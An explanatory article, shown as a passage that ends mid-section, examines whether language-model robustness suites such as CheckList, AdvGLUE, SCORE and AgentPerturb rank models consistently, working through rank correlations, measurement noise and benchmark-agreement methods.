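# Whether Different Text Robustness Suites Rank Models Consistently

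## What text robustness suites measure, and what agreement between them would mean

A text robustness suite is a library or benchmark that alters a test's inputs in ways that should not affect the correct answers, and measures how a language model's results change. Ordinary benchmarks consist of tidy text, but people who use language models misspell words, paste in stray formatting and phrase the same request in many ways. Researchers have built many of these suites since 2020, at first for models trained on a single task such as sentiment classification and later for general-purpose language models. Any suite that scores several models also ranks them, but a reader can safely take the top model to be robust in general only if other suites, with other alterations, would also rank it first.

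It can fail with as few as two models. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, ran Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's much smaller Qwen 3 4B on six multiple-choice benchmarks, before and after altering the questions. Under misspellings and other word-level noise, Llama lost 7.08 percentage points of accuracy and Qwen lost 9.27. Under added text, such as a persona or an emotional appeal, Llama lost 5.31 points and Qwen only 0.79. (Each figure is the loss from the most damaging edit of its group, averaged over the benchmarks.)

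Whether Llama or Qwen is more robust depends on which alterations a suite includes and how much weight it gives each one. A suite of word-level noise and paraphrases would favour Llama, which loses 3.5 points on average, compared with 5.2 for Qwen. A suite of added text and padding (strings of quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt) would favour Qwen, which loses 4.0 points on average, compared with 7.9 for Llama. We calculated these averages from the published table. A smaller loss doesn't necessarily mean that a model answers more of the altered questions correctly, because its score may have been lower to begin with.

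### Perturbations, families and severity

A perturbation is a change to an input that should not change the correct answer. A transformation is the code or rule that makes the change, and a family is a group of perturbations of the same kind. The table shows the main families applied to the question "What is the capital of France?"

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Word-level noise | What is teh captial of France? |
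| Character changes | wHat Is tHe cApital of FrAnce? |
| Formatting | The same words, with a line break after "capital" |
| Padding | """What is the capital of France?""" |
| Added text | I'm really anxious about this one. What is the capital of France? |
| Paraphrase | Which city is France's capital? |
| Answer order | "Paris" moves from option A to option C |

There is no standard list of perturbation families. Tran (2026) sorts the 68 perturbations in the software library *perturber* into eleven families, while Romanou and colleagues use four. They also classify similar perturbations differently. Tran puts a doubled space between words under formatting, while Romanou and colleagues group inserted spaces with typos.

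Severity is how strongly a perturbation acts, for example the share of words that receive a typo. Suites set it very differently. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) collects 16 published methods for fooling language classifiers, with varying limits on editing. One method can change at most 20% of the words in a text, others 40% or 50%, and another no more than two words.

Robustness scores depend heavily on the condition that edits leave the correct answer unchanged. If an edit spoils a question, missing the expected answer doesn't reveal a weakness in the model, and the suite overstates how fragile the model is. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 90% of the examples altered by automatic attack methods either changed the original meaning or misled the human annotators as well. *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) deliberately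 relaxes the condition from strict equivalence to something nearer loose paraphrase. Gentler edits preserve meaning more reliably, and Romanou and colleagues report that 99.8% of judged cases kept all the crucial information. Two suites can therefore disagree about models simply because one team checked its edits more strictly than the other.

### From altered inputs to a score

Running a model on the original inputs gives its clean accuracy, and running it on the altered inputs gives its perturbed accuracy. From these come two measures of loss:

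- drop = clean accuracy − perturbed accuracy
- relative drop = drop ÷ clean accuracy

Perturbed accuracy, absolute drop and relative drop can favour different models. Suppose model X's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% under perturbation, and model Y's falls from 50% to 43%. X has the higher perturbed accuracy and the smaller relative drop (11% against 14%), but Y has the smaller absolute drop (7 points against 10).

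Published tables contain such reversals. In *TextFlint*, Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested ten models on named entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations in a text. They measured F1, which combines the share of marked names that are right with the share of true names that the model finds. When they joined several sentences into one input, Flair's score fell from 92.25 to 90.73, while the score of uncased BERT, a widely used language model of the time, fell from 90.41 to 90.05. Flair still scored higher on the altered text, but BERT lost far less.

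Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, because an edit may turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Tran found that swapping easily confused words ("their" for "there") left accuracy nearly unchanged on every model tested, yet changed about fifty of each model's answers. Consistency measures these changes. In its strict form, it is the share of test items on which a model gives the same answer to every version of the input, whether or not the answer is right.

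*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) uses a softer version, the consistency rate, which is the share of matching pairs among a model's answers to each item, averaged over items. If a model answers A to eight wordings of a question and B to the other two, 29 of the 45 pairs match, so the item contributes 64%. Under the strict definition it contributes nothing. *SCORE* also tested Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, repeating the same input under five random seeds. The consistency rate was 83.3%, but the model gave the same answer all five times on only 73.4% of the items.

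The term "worst-case score" covers two different quantities. The first is the lowest accuracy a model reaches over a fixed set of variations. On AGIEval, a set of exam questions, Nalbandyan and colleagues found that Yi-1.5 34B and Llama 3 70B were close in their highest accuracy (71.1% and 72.4%) but much further apart in their lowest (60.6% and 68.8%). The second quantity is stricter, because a model earns credit for an item only if it answers it correctly under every edit tried. Over the same set of edits, this per-item score is never higher than the lowest accuracy under any single edit, which is never higher than the average accuracy.

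A per-item worst case also depends on how hard somebody looks for it. Morris and colleagues trained a small sentiment classifier that scored 77.30% on clean text. Its accuracy fell to 59.01% under an attack that imitates typing slips and to 2.23% under TextFooler, which swaps important words for near-synonyms.

### The main suites

In some suites, the edits don't depend on the model being tested. CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), adapts a method from software testing in which users list the abilities a task requires and write tests for each. Its invariance tests are perturbations as defined above. A test might change the city in a tweet about an airline and count any change in the model's prediction as a failure, so it needs no correct labels. CheckList reports a failure rate for each test. In the 2020 results for five sentiment systems, BERT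 failed slightly less often than Microsoft's commercial system when two neighbouring letters were swapped (5.2% against 5.6%), but more often when a random web address or user handle was added to the tweet (11.4% against 9.6%). RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, had the lowest failure rate on both tests. The 0.4-point gap between BERT and Microsoft's system on the letter-swap test is weak evidence that their ranking really reverses between the two tests.

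TextFlint is much larger, with 20 general and 60 task-specific transformations covering 12 tasks. It reports each model's score before and after each transformation. NL-Augmenter has 117 transformations, contributed by researchers in many subfields, and 23 filters that select subsets of a dataset. Dhole and colleagues built it to measure average performance under the transformations and left worst-case testing for later.

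Robustness Gym, from Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021), is a toolkit that combines four kinds of test: transformations, adversarial attacks, separate evaluation sets, and subpopulations, which are parts of the original data such as very short film reviews. It gives a score for each slice of data. Subpopulations are unaltered, so a "robustness report" from this toolkit can mix results on perturbed text with results on text that was already difficult.

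Other suites search for the edits that do the most harm. In TextAttack, an attack consists of a goal (usually a wrong classification), constraints on what may change, a transformation that proposes edits, and a search method that queries the model repeatedly until an edit works. In one example, changing "perfect performance by the actor" to "spotless performance by the actor" switched a classifier's prediction from positive to negative. TextAttack reports the attack's success rate, the share of words changed, and the model's accuracy under attack. Because the search is run separately for each model, two models in the same comparison are tested on different altered texts.

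AdvGLUE, the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, avoids this by freezing the test set. They applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, discarded word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words, and had people filter the rest. Scores use the ordinary GLUE metrics. ELECTRA Large, a strong model at the time, averaged 93.16 on GLUE but 41.69 on AdvGLUE. Automatically generated examples entered the set only if they fooled versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which biases it towards the weaknesses of that generation of models.

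PromptRobust, which Kaijie Zhu and colleagues released in 2023, applies the adversarial approach to the prompts that instruct large language models. It is part of a line of work called PromptBench, whose score Nalbandyan and colleagues describe as a worst-case measure of how much accuracy degrades under various attacks. They object that such attacks can be unrealistic and can change the meaning considerably.

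SCORE uses ten ordinary prompts that nobody tuned to raise or lower accuracy. It also changes the order of the answer options and, in a separate test, changes the random seed without changing the input. It covers MMLU-Pro, AGIEval and the mathematics set MATH, though it doesn't reorder options for MATH. It reports mean, lowest and highest accuracy alongside the consistency rate. HELM, an earlier and broader evaluation, tested robustness more narrowly, mostly with typos and other character-level changes.

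### Four reasons for two rankings to differ

CheckList and AdvGLUE both test models on typos, but the tests have little else in common, so they may not agree on how well a model resists typos. CheckList's sentiment test uses tweets about airlines, while AdvGLUE includes typos in five tasks, among them duplicate-question detection and inference between sentences. CheckList swaps one character with its neighbour. The method behind AdvGLUE's typos first finds the words that matter most to a model and then misspells them. It can edit as much as 15% of the words, a larger change than one swap in a tweet. The scoring also differs, since CheckList counts how often a model's prediction changes and AdvGLUE counts correct answers.

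If the two suites rank a set of models differently, the cause could be the task, the perturbation, the severity, the score, or some combination. To isolate one cause, a researcher has to hold the other three fixed, but a comparison of two published leaderboards holds none of them fixed. Tran similarly complains that researchers across the field write their own version of the edits for each study and report them under familiar names.

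### Three questions about agreement

Someone choosing a model for messy input needs to know whether models keep the same order by perturbed accuracy from one suite to another. Researchers usually measure this with a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 for how far two orderings agree. But perturbed accuracy depends partly on clean accuracy, so two suites may agree mainly because the same models were already better on unaltered text. The entity recognition results of Gui and colleagues show this pattern for one edit but not for another. When names were misspelled, the three models with the highest clean scores (Flair, Pooled-Flair and ELMo) stayed on top in the same order. When acronyms were spelled out in full, the two versions of BERT moved to the top and Flair fell to fourth.

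Suites can also be compared on whether they rank models in the same order by drop in performance or by consistency. These scores don't directly include a model's starting performance, and they come closer to what people usually mean by robustness. They can rank models very differently from accuracy. Across the prompts in SCORE, Llama 3.1 70B had a mean accuracy on MMLU-Pro 6.6 points higher than that of its predecessor, Llama 3 70B, but a slightly lower consistency rate (70.8% against 72%). A claim that two suites agree therefore means little without the score used to compare them.

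Transfer occurs when training a model on one family of perturbations, such as typos, improves its results on another, such as paraphrases. Matching rankings don't show that this happens. Larger models might do better on both typos and paraphrases, which would make the two rankings agree, but training one of those models on typos could still leave its results on paraphrases unchanged. Testing for transfer requires training a model on one family and comparing its results on another with those of a copy without that training.

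## How agreement between two robustness rankings is measured

Researchers usually measure agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau (τ) or Spearman's rho (ρ). Both are 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The result depends on the score used to rank the models, how noisy that score is, how many models are ranked, and how similar the models are, as well as on how alike the two robustness suites are.

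### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

Kendall's tau compares models two at a time. A pair agrees if the same model is ahead in both rankings, and opposes if the order flips. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten models make 45. Tau is the surplus of agreeing pairs as a share of all pairs:

τ = (agreeing pairs − opposing pairs) ÷ [n(n − 1)/2]

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.6 means that 80% of the pairs agree and 20% oppose.

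Spearman's rho starts from d, the difference between a model's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation coefficient applied to ranks instead of scores. Like Kendall's tau, it falls with every pair of models that the two rankings put in opposite order, but it weights each pair by how far apart the two models are in one of the rankings. A pair ranked first and tenth there counts nine times as much as a pair of neighbours. On the same data, rho is usually further from zero than tau, so a rho of 0.6 and a tau of 0.6 don't describe equal agreement.

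### Ten models on two agent benchmarks

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models as agents, which work through a task in many steps by calling software tools. Each perturbation edited one of four inputs: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier conversation, or the tool descriptions. The edit removed information, added irrelevant information, or made some information incorrect. The four inputs and three types of edit give 12 perturbation families.

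Xu and colleagues applied all 12 families to 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon covers tasks across ordinary software applications and grades them pass or fail. The models, families and agent software were the same on both benchmarks, so this comparison controls for more than a comparison of two published leaderboards would.

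The table gives their results, with our ranks in brackets. Rank 1 is the highest perturbed score or the smallest relative drop.

| Model | APEX clean | APEX perturbed | APEX relative drop | Toolathlon clean | Toolathlon perturbed | Toolathlon relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 (1) | 5.7% (3) | 34.0 | 29.7 (1) | 12.6% (2) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 (2) | 4.4% (2) | 32.0 | 24.1 (3) | 24.7% (5) |
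| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 (3) | 15.8% (6) | 32.0 | 28.3 (2) | 11.6% (1) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 (4) | 14.1% (4) | 24.0 | 16.4 (7) | 31.7% (7) |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 (5) | 15.5% (5) | 16.0 | 8.3 (8) | 48.1% (9) |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 (6) | 27.4% (7) | 16.0 | 7.1 (9.5) | 55.6% (10) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 (7) | 46.6% (10) | 28.0 | 21.4 (5) | 23.6% (4) |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 (8) | 2.5% (1) | 32.0 | 23.0 (4) | 28.1% (6) |
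| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 (9) | 43.1% (9) | 12.0 | 7.1 (9.5) | 40.8% (8) |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 (10) | 40.5% (8) | 24.0 | 18.7 (6) | 22.1% (3) |

Take the ranks by perturbed score first. Kimi-K3 is eighth on APEX-Agents and fourth on Toolathlon, so its d is 4 and its d² is 16. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max tie for ninth place on Toolathlon, so each gets a rank of 9.5. The ten squared differences add up to 68.5, which gives ρ = 1 − (6 × 68.5) ÷ 990 = 0.58. (This and the other correlations between columns of the table are our own arithmetic.)

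Tau compares how the two benchmarks order each pair of models. GPT-5.6-Sol beats Kimi-K3 on both benchmarks, so the benchmarks agree on that pair. Kimi-K2.6 beats Kimi-K3 on APEX-Agents but loses to it on Toolathlon, so they disagree on that pair. They agree on 32 of the 45 pairs and disagree on 12, and one pair is tied, which gives τ = (32 − 12) ÷ 45 = 0.44.

The two suites agree far less when models are ranked by relative drop. The squared differences add up to 156, and ρ falls to 0.05. Only 24 pairs agree while 21 oppose, so τ is 0.07. Knowing which of two models lost the smaller share of its score on APEX-Agents is barely better than a coin toss for predicting which lost the smaller share on Toolathlon. Xu and colleagues also describe the two robustness rankings as almost independent.

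### What clean ability contributes

The gap between 0.58 and 0.05 comes partly from how the scores are built. A perturbed score is the clean score multiplied by the share that survives:

perturbed score = clean score × (1 − relative drop)

Models that score well on one benchmark's unaltered tasks tend to score well on the other's, and here these clean scores correlate at 0.42. The perturbed scores on both benchmarks also reflect this shared ability. Dividing a model's drop in score by its clean score removes most of that influence. Some can remain, since on Toolathlon the models with higher clean scores also tended to lose a smaller share of them.

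The absolute drop is a poor substitute here. Ranking models by points lost gives a correlation of −0.41 between the two benchmarks. Qwen3.8-Max has the third-smallest absolute drop on Toolathlon (4.9 points), but it started with only 12 points and lost about 41% of them.

Partial correlation is a more general way to remove a shared influence. It is the correlation left between two measures, x and y, after taking out whatever a third measure, z, predicts in each:

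r(xy, holding z fixed) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) ÷ √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

Let x and y be the models' perturbed ranks on APEX-Agents and Toolathlon, and z their clean ranks on Toolathlon. The three correlations are r_xy = 0.584, r_xz = 0.580 and r_yz = 0.975. Using the formula to hold z fixed reduces the agreement from 0.58 to 0.10. Holding the clean APEX-Agents ranks fixed instead leaves 0.43, and holding both sets of clean ranks fixed leaves about 0.02. These results are fragile, because there are only ten models and the clean and perturbed ranks on Toolathlon are nearly identical. But like the relative drops, they indicate that most of the agreement between the perturbed scores reflects which models were better to begin with.

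### Which tasks are hit, and by what

Xu and colleagues used partial correlation for a different purpose, to test whether different families of perturbation hurt the same tasks. They used 75 model-task pairs covering 25 tasks, which implies three models. For each pair and family, they divided the change in score by the model's average clean score, then ranked the results within the family. They then removed from these ranks whatever the clean result and the model's identity could predict, and correlated what remained across families.

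Removing the clean result matters here because all 12 drops for a given pair are measured from the same clean run. If the model scored high on that run by chance, all 12 drops look larger, and the families seem to agree only because they share that clean score.

Of the 66 correlations between families, 58 had 95% intervals that excluded zero. Families that edit the same input correlated at 0.45 on average, families that share only a type of edit at 0.37, and families that share neither at 0.39. Xu and colleagues conclude that where an edit is made matters more than its type. The difference is small, though, and the intervals for both comparisons have lower bounds that round to 0.00. The strongest single correlation (0.66) was between removing context and making the user's request incorrect, which share neither input nor edit type.

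This analysis shows that if performance on a task drops under one perturbation, it is likely to drop under others. It can't show that the families rank the models alike, because it removes the differences between models before calculating anything.

The two benchmarks can also rank models differently by drop because different families of edits do the most damage on each. For the five models with full results by family, edits to procedures and added irrelevant information did the most damage on APEX-Agents, though several families had about equal effects. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other family. A model's rank by drop on Toolathlon therefore depends heavily on how well it copes with an incomplete request, even though both benchmarks contain the same 12 families in equal numbers.

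Coping with an incomplete request and ignoring a typo are different skills. Two of the three types of edit in AgentPerturb remove or falsify information, so not all of its perturbations preserve meaning. They do preserve the goal and the correct answer, and an independent language model checked that the answer could still be reached. When information is missing, the agent may have to ask a simulated user for it.

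In one task, an agent had to work out how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The edit deleted a necessary figure from the earlier conversation, but the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent did not look it up or ask for it, and answered $2,097 million instead of $5,871.6 million.

Xu and colleagues also read all 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed the clean task and failed the altered one. In 27 of them, the model's output didn't mention that anything might be wrong. A drop on this suite therefore partly measures whether a model detects bad information and responds to it. A suite of spelling errors and paraphrases doesn't test that, so a low correlation between the two suites would not be surprising.

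### How noise lowers the correlation

Language models don't always give the same answers, so their scores would change somewhat if they took the same test again. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. Reliability is the variance of the true scores across models divided by the variance of the observed scores, and it runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise).

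Random errors in two separate tests have nothing to do with each other, so on average they add nothing to the covariance between the tests. They do increase the variance of each test, and a correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the two variances multiplied together. It follows that

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two tests have a true correlation of 0.8, their observed correlation will be about 0.72 when both have a reliability of 0.9, and 0.40 when both have a reliability of 0.5. The formula is exact for Pearson correlations in a large group of models and a good approximation for rank correlations.

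Drops suffer more from this than accuracies do. Subtracting one score from another adds their errors together, while the ability that both scores have in common cancels out. What is left has less signal and more noise. Suppose clean and perturbed accuracy vary equally across models, have the same reliability R and correlate with each other at r. Then

reliability of the drop = (R − r) ÷ (1 − r)

With R = 0.9 and r = 0.8, the drop has a reliability of only 0.5. A true correlation of 0.8 would then be measured as 0.40 using drops, but as 0.72 using perturbed accuracies. Ranking by drop can therefore produce a lower correlation than ranking by perturbed accuracy even if the models' robustness is just as consistent across benchmarks as their ability. Relative drops have the same problem because they are calculated from the same subtraction.

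Each clean score in AgentPerturb comes from 25 tasks with one run each, so a single task is worth 4 points on Toolathlon. (GPT-5.6-Sol's 34.0 is the only clean Toolathlon score that isn't a multiple of 4.) The largest and smallest drops on that benchmark are only 5.3 points apart. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro had failed one more clean task, it would have ranked third, with a relative drop of 13.9% instead of 24.7%. If it had passed one more, it would have ranked seventh, with a drop of 33.1%.

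The perturbed scores are steadier because each combines 300 runs, although these runs cover 12 versions of each of 25 tasks, not 300 separate tasks. Clean and perturbed scores on Toolathlon also correlate at 0.97, so any real differences between the drops are likely to be small.

With only one run per task, there is no direct way to estimate how reliable these drops are. If their reliability were 0.3 on both benchmarks, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.18, and ten models are far too few to tell 0.18 from 0.05. The AgentPerturb results therefore show that a buyer can't use the ranking by drop on one benchmark to predict the ranking on the other, but they don't establish that robustness on the two benchmarks is unrelated, because noise could also explain the weak correlation.

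A researcher can run each suite twice to tell whether a low correlation between their rankings reflects real disagreement or measurement noise. The correlation between a suite's two rankings estimates its reliability. Dividing the observed correlation between the suites by √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are their reliabilities, estimates what the correlation would be without noise. This correction becomes unstable when reliability is low, because it divides one small, uncertain number by another.

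### Scores that count changed answers

Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested seven models on rephrased and misspelled questions. They objected to averaging each question's relative drop in score, because this treats gains and losses unequally. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a drop of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a "drop" of −700%. If a model gets the original question wrong and an altered version right, calculating the relative drop would require dividing by zero.

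In its place they used Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, p for the original question and q for the average over its altered versions:

h = 2 arcsin √q − 2 arcsin √p

It ranges from −1 to 1 when divided by π, with −0.5 for the fall and +0.5 for the rise. The average of its absolute value over all questions measures how much a model's results change in either direction.

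By that average, Flan-T5-XXL was the most robust of the seven models but not the most accurate. Its mean accuracy over the three datasets was about 61%, compared with 69% for Mixtral (our averages). On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the three most accurate models were also the three whose results changed most. Flan-T5-XXL answered only 13% of those questions correctly, so it had few correct answers to lose. On the reading test BoolQ, however, Flan-UL2 was both the most accurate model and the most robust.

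Averaging absolute changes can also reveal instability that doesn't show up in accuracy. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of nonsense words in front of benchmark questions and tested eight models. They estimated each model's chance of answering each question correctly with and without the nonsense words, using 20 answers for each estimate. Their instability measure is the average absolute change in that chance. If one question goes from 90% to 50% and another from 50% to 90%, accuracy doesn't change but instability is 40 percentage points.

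On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, Grok 4.20 without reasoning gained 0.1 points of accuracy and GPT-5.5 gained 0.3. A ranking by drop in accuracy would put only DeepSeek-V4-Pro between them. But GPT-5.5 ranks first of the eight models on instability, with 2.4 points, and Grok ranks sixth, with 5.4. Zhang and colleagues also report the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 26.2 points on those questions, while its overall accuracy fell by only 2.1.

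Random gains and losses cancel out in an average drop, but they add up in this measure because it uses absolute values, so even a perfectly steady model would seem unstable. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues drew simulated "perturbed" results from the answers given without the added words, calculated the instability that chance alone produced, and subtracted it. All the instability figures above include this correction.

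With this repeated sampling and a single kind of perturbation, the models keep a fairly similar order across benchmarks. We calculate correlations of 0.67 to 0.86 between the instability rankings on MMLU-Pro, GPQA (science questions) and SimpleQA (factual questions). Part of this agreement comes from Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite taking the last two places on all three. Still, the contrast with AgentPerturb suggests that sensitivity rankings can agree well when the measurements are careful and the perturbation stays the same.

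The agreement is about models, not individual questions. On MMLU-Pro, the changes on individual questions had a mean correlation of 0.00 between models. Even for a single model, which questions are affected depends on how much text is added. GPT-5.4's changes with 10 tokens of made-up words had a correlation of 0.59 with its changes at 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with its changes at 10,000.

A count of changed answers doesn't show whether the changes reduced accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano, each changed about 19.5% of their answers under the same perturbation. Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest instability of any model on GPQA (13.6 points), yet its accuracy rose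 by 8.5 points.

Low instability can also be misleading. GPT-4.1's score moved by only 1 point on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which it scored 3.8%. Zhang and colleagues warn that a change this small may occur because the score had little room to fall.

None of these scores includes the number of tokens a model uses. Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on average when it succeeded on the altered tasks in AgentPerturb than when it succeeded on the clean ones. A few very long runs caused the increase, and the typical run used about as many tokens as on the clean tasks.

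### Few models, or models of similar strength

With ten models, chance alone can produce a sizeable correlation. If two rankings were unrelated, rho would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), or about 0.33, and would fall outside ±0.65 about one time in twenty. The 0.58 for perturbed scores in AgentPerturb is inside that range. A single model can also change the correlation noticeably. Leaving out DeepSeek-V4-Flash raises the correlation between relative drops from 0.05 to 0.23, while leaving out GPT-5.6-Sol lowers it to −0.10.

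The spread of ability matters as much as the number of models. GPT-5.6-Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 5 take the top three places by perturbed score on both benchmarks. Of the 32 agreeing pairs, 21 include one of these three and one of the other seven models. Among those seven, 9 pairs are in the same order on both benchmarks and 11 are in opposite orders, and rho is −0.20. The two benchmarks therefore put the same three models on top but rank the rest with almost no consistency.

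Agreement between ordinary benchmarks also depends on which models are compared. *Benchmark Meta2 Evaluation* (Perlitz et al., 2024, also titled *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*) compared more than 40 benchmarks, using results for over 200 models up to January 2024. When the set of models was small, the correlation between two benchmarks had a standard deviation of up to about 0.25 across different sets. The tau between Chatbot Arena (a ranking by human votes) and MT-Bench, both tests of general conversation, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99. For a given number of models, agreement was lower among models close together in the ranking than among models picked at random, and benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three.

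Perlitz and colleagues make four recommendations, and their software package BenchBench carries them out:

- Compare a new benchmark with the combined results of several established ones. One choice of partner can mislead, as when AlpacaEval 2 correlated at 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but at 0.57 with MT-Bench.
- Use at least ten models, picked at random from the full range of sizes and types.
- Report agreement at several levels of detail, for example among groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models.
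- Judge a correlation against those that other benchmarks reach with the same reference, and not against a fixed cutoff such as 0.7 or 0.8. They count two benchmarks as agreeing unless their correlation falls more than one standard deviation below that average.

Combining an aggregate reference, a better choice of models and a data-driven way of interpreting the correlation cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

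This advice needs adapting for robustness suites. Perlitz and colleagues studied benchmarks of general ability, where better models are supposed to score higher. Two robustness suites that rank models by perturbed accuracy could pass their test just because some of the models are strong and others weak, and picking models from the full range makes this more likely. The test is more informative when the rankings, and the correlations used for comparison, are based on accuracy drops or consistency. Someone choosing between a few leading models should look at the agreement among closely ranked models, which will usually be much lower than the agreement across the whole field.

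## Whether models keep their order when a benchmark is perturbed

Several studies rank models on a benchmark's original questions, rank them again on altered ones, and correlate the two rankings. Rewording the questions usually lowers scores but leaves most of the order intact. Changing the answer options or the instructions has shifted models' ranks much more, although most of that evidence comes from models released before 2025.

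### Rewording the questions

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models, from the tiny Gemma 3 270M to GPT-5-mini, on three benchmarks. It used 15,858 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 1,000 from SQuAD, where each answer appears in a Wikipedia passage. The third benchmark, AMEGA, has 135 open questions about clinical cases, and answers are scored out of 50 for how well they follow medical guidelines.

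Each benchmark had two altered versions, one lexical and one syntactic. For the lexical version, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms. For the syntactic version, a parser identified the parts of each sentence, a set of rules selected a change the grammar allowed, such as from active to passive voice, and Llama rewrote the sentence. The table gives the average drop in score and Kendall's tau between the clean and perturbed rankings.

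| Benchmark | Synonyms: average drop | Synonyms: tau | Syntax: average drop | Syntax: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.72 points | 0.98 | 1.64 points | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 3.38 points | 0.93 | 2.72 points | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | 1.25 of 50 | 0.89 | 0.54 of 50 | 0.87 |

Twenty-three models make 253 pairs, so a tau of 0.98 means only two or three pairs changed order, and 0.87 means about 16 did. Synonyms on MMLU caused the largest average drop but almost no reordering.

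Some of that drop may come from questions that the perturbation spoiled. In one published example, the correct answer to a question about Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs", the standard name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". A model that can identify the theory by its standard name could understandably miss the reworded answer.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, paraphrased the questions more freely and left the answer options unchanged. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, and 34 models answered every version. Lunardi and colleagues then built 1,000 versions of each benchmark, randomly choosing the original or one of the paraphrases for each question, and ranked the models by their median accuracy across these versions.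 Tau between this ranking and the original one was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original wording than on the reworded versions, and only one scored lower.

This method favours a high tau. Every random version kept some questions in their original wording, and taking the median over 1,000 versions removes most of the effect of chance in any single paraphrase. The models' average accuracies also ranged widely, from 24%, about what guessing would give, to 87%. But the top five models were only about a point apart, so a high tau across all 34 gives little assurance about the order of those five.

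Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared model rankings on original and paraphrased questions to see whether models that had seen test questions during training ranked too high. They reanalysed published results for 47 older models, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, on four benchmarks. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997 across all the questions and 0.976 to 0.990 on the separate benchmarks. In the combined ranking, no model moved more than three places.

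HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, had the lowest of those correlations, 0.976. Paraphrasing made its questions much harder, and the uncontaminated Llama 2 baseline models lost about 21 points. A perturbation can therefore lower scores sharply and still leave the ranking almost unchanged, if it lowers most models' scores by a similar amount.

Memorisation can change how models rank when a benchmark is perturbed. Xiao and Cheng included models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When paraphrases replaced the original questions, one of these models fell 17 places and another fell 10.

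### Changing the answer options or the instructions

Rankings moved much more when Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, changed the answer options. They tested 11 models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Phi families. On three MMLU subjects, with about 300 questions in all, they shuffled the options. Tau was 0.564, which means that 12 of the 55 pairs of models swapped places. Yi 6B fell from third to ninth. (The paper's text defines a coefficient that runs from 0 to 1, but its published accuracies reproduce 0.564 as an ordinary tau.)

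Chance could account for some of this. An accuracy of 40% on 300 questions has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and six of the models started within about 6 points of each other. But Alzahrani and colleagues also ran a test on all 14,042 MMLU questions, where the standard error is below half a point, with the correct answer in the same position throughout. Tau with the original ranking was 0.455 when the answer was always A, 0.527 for both B and C, and 0.855 for D.

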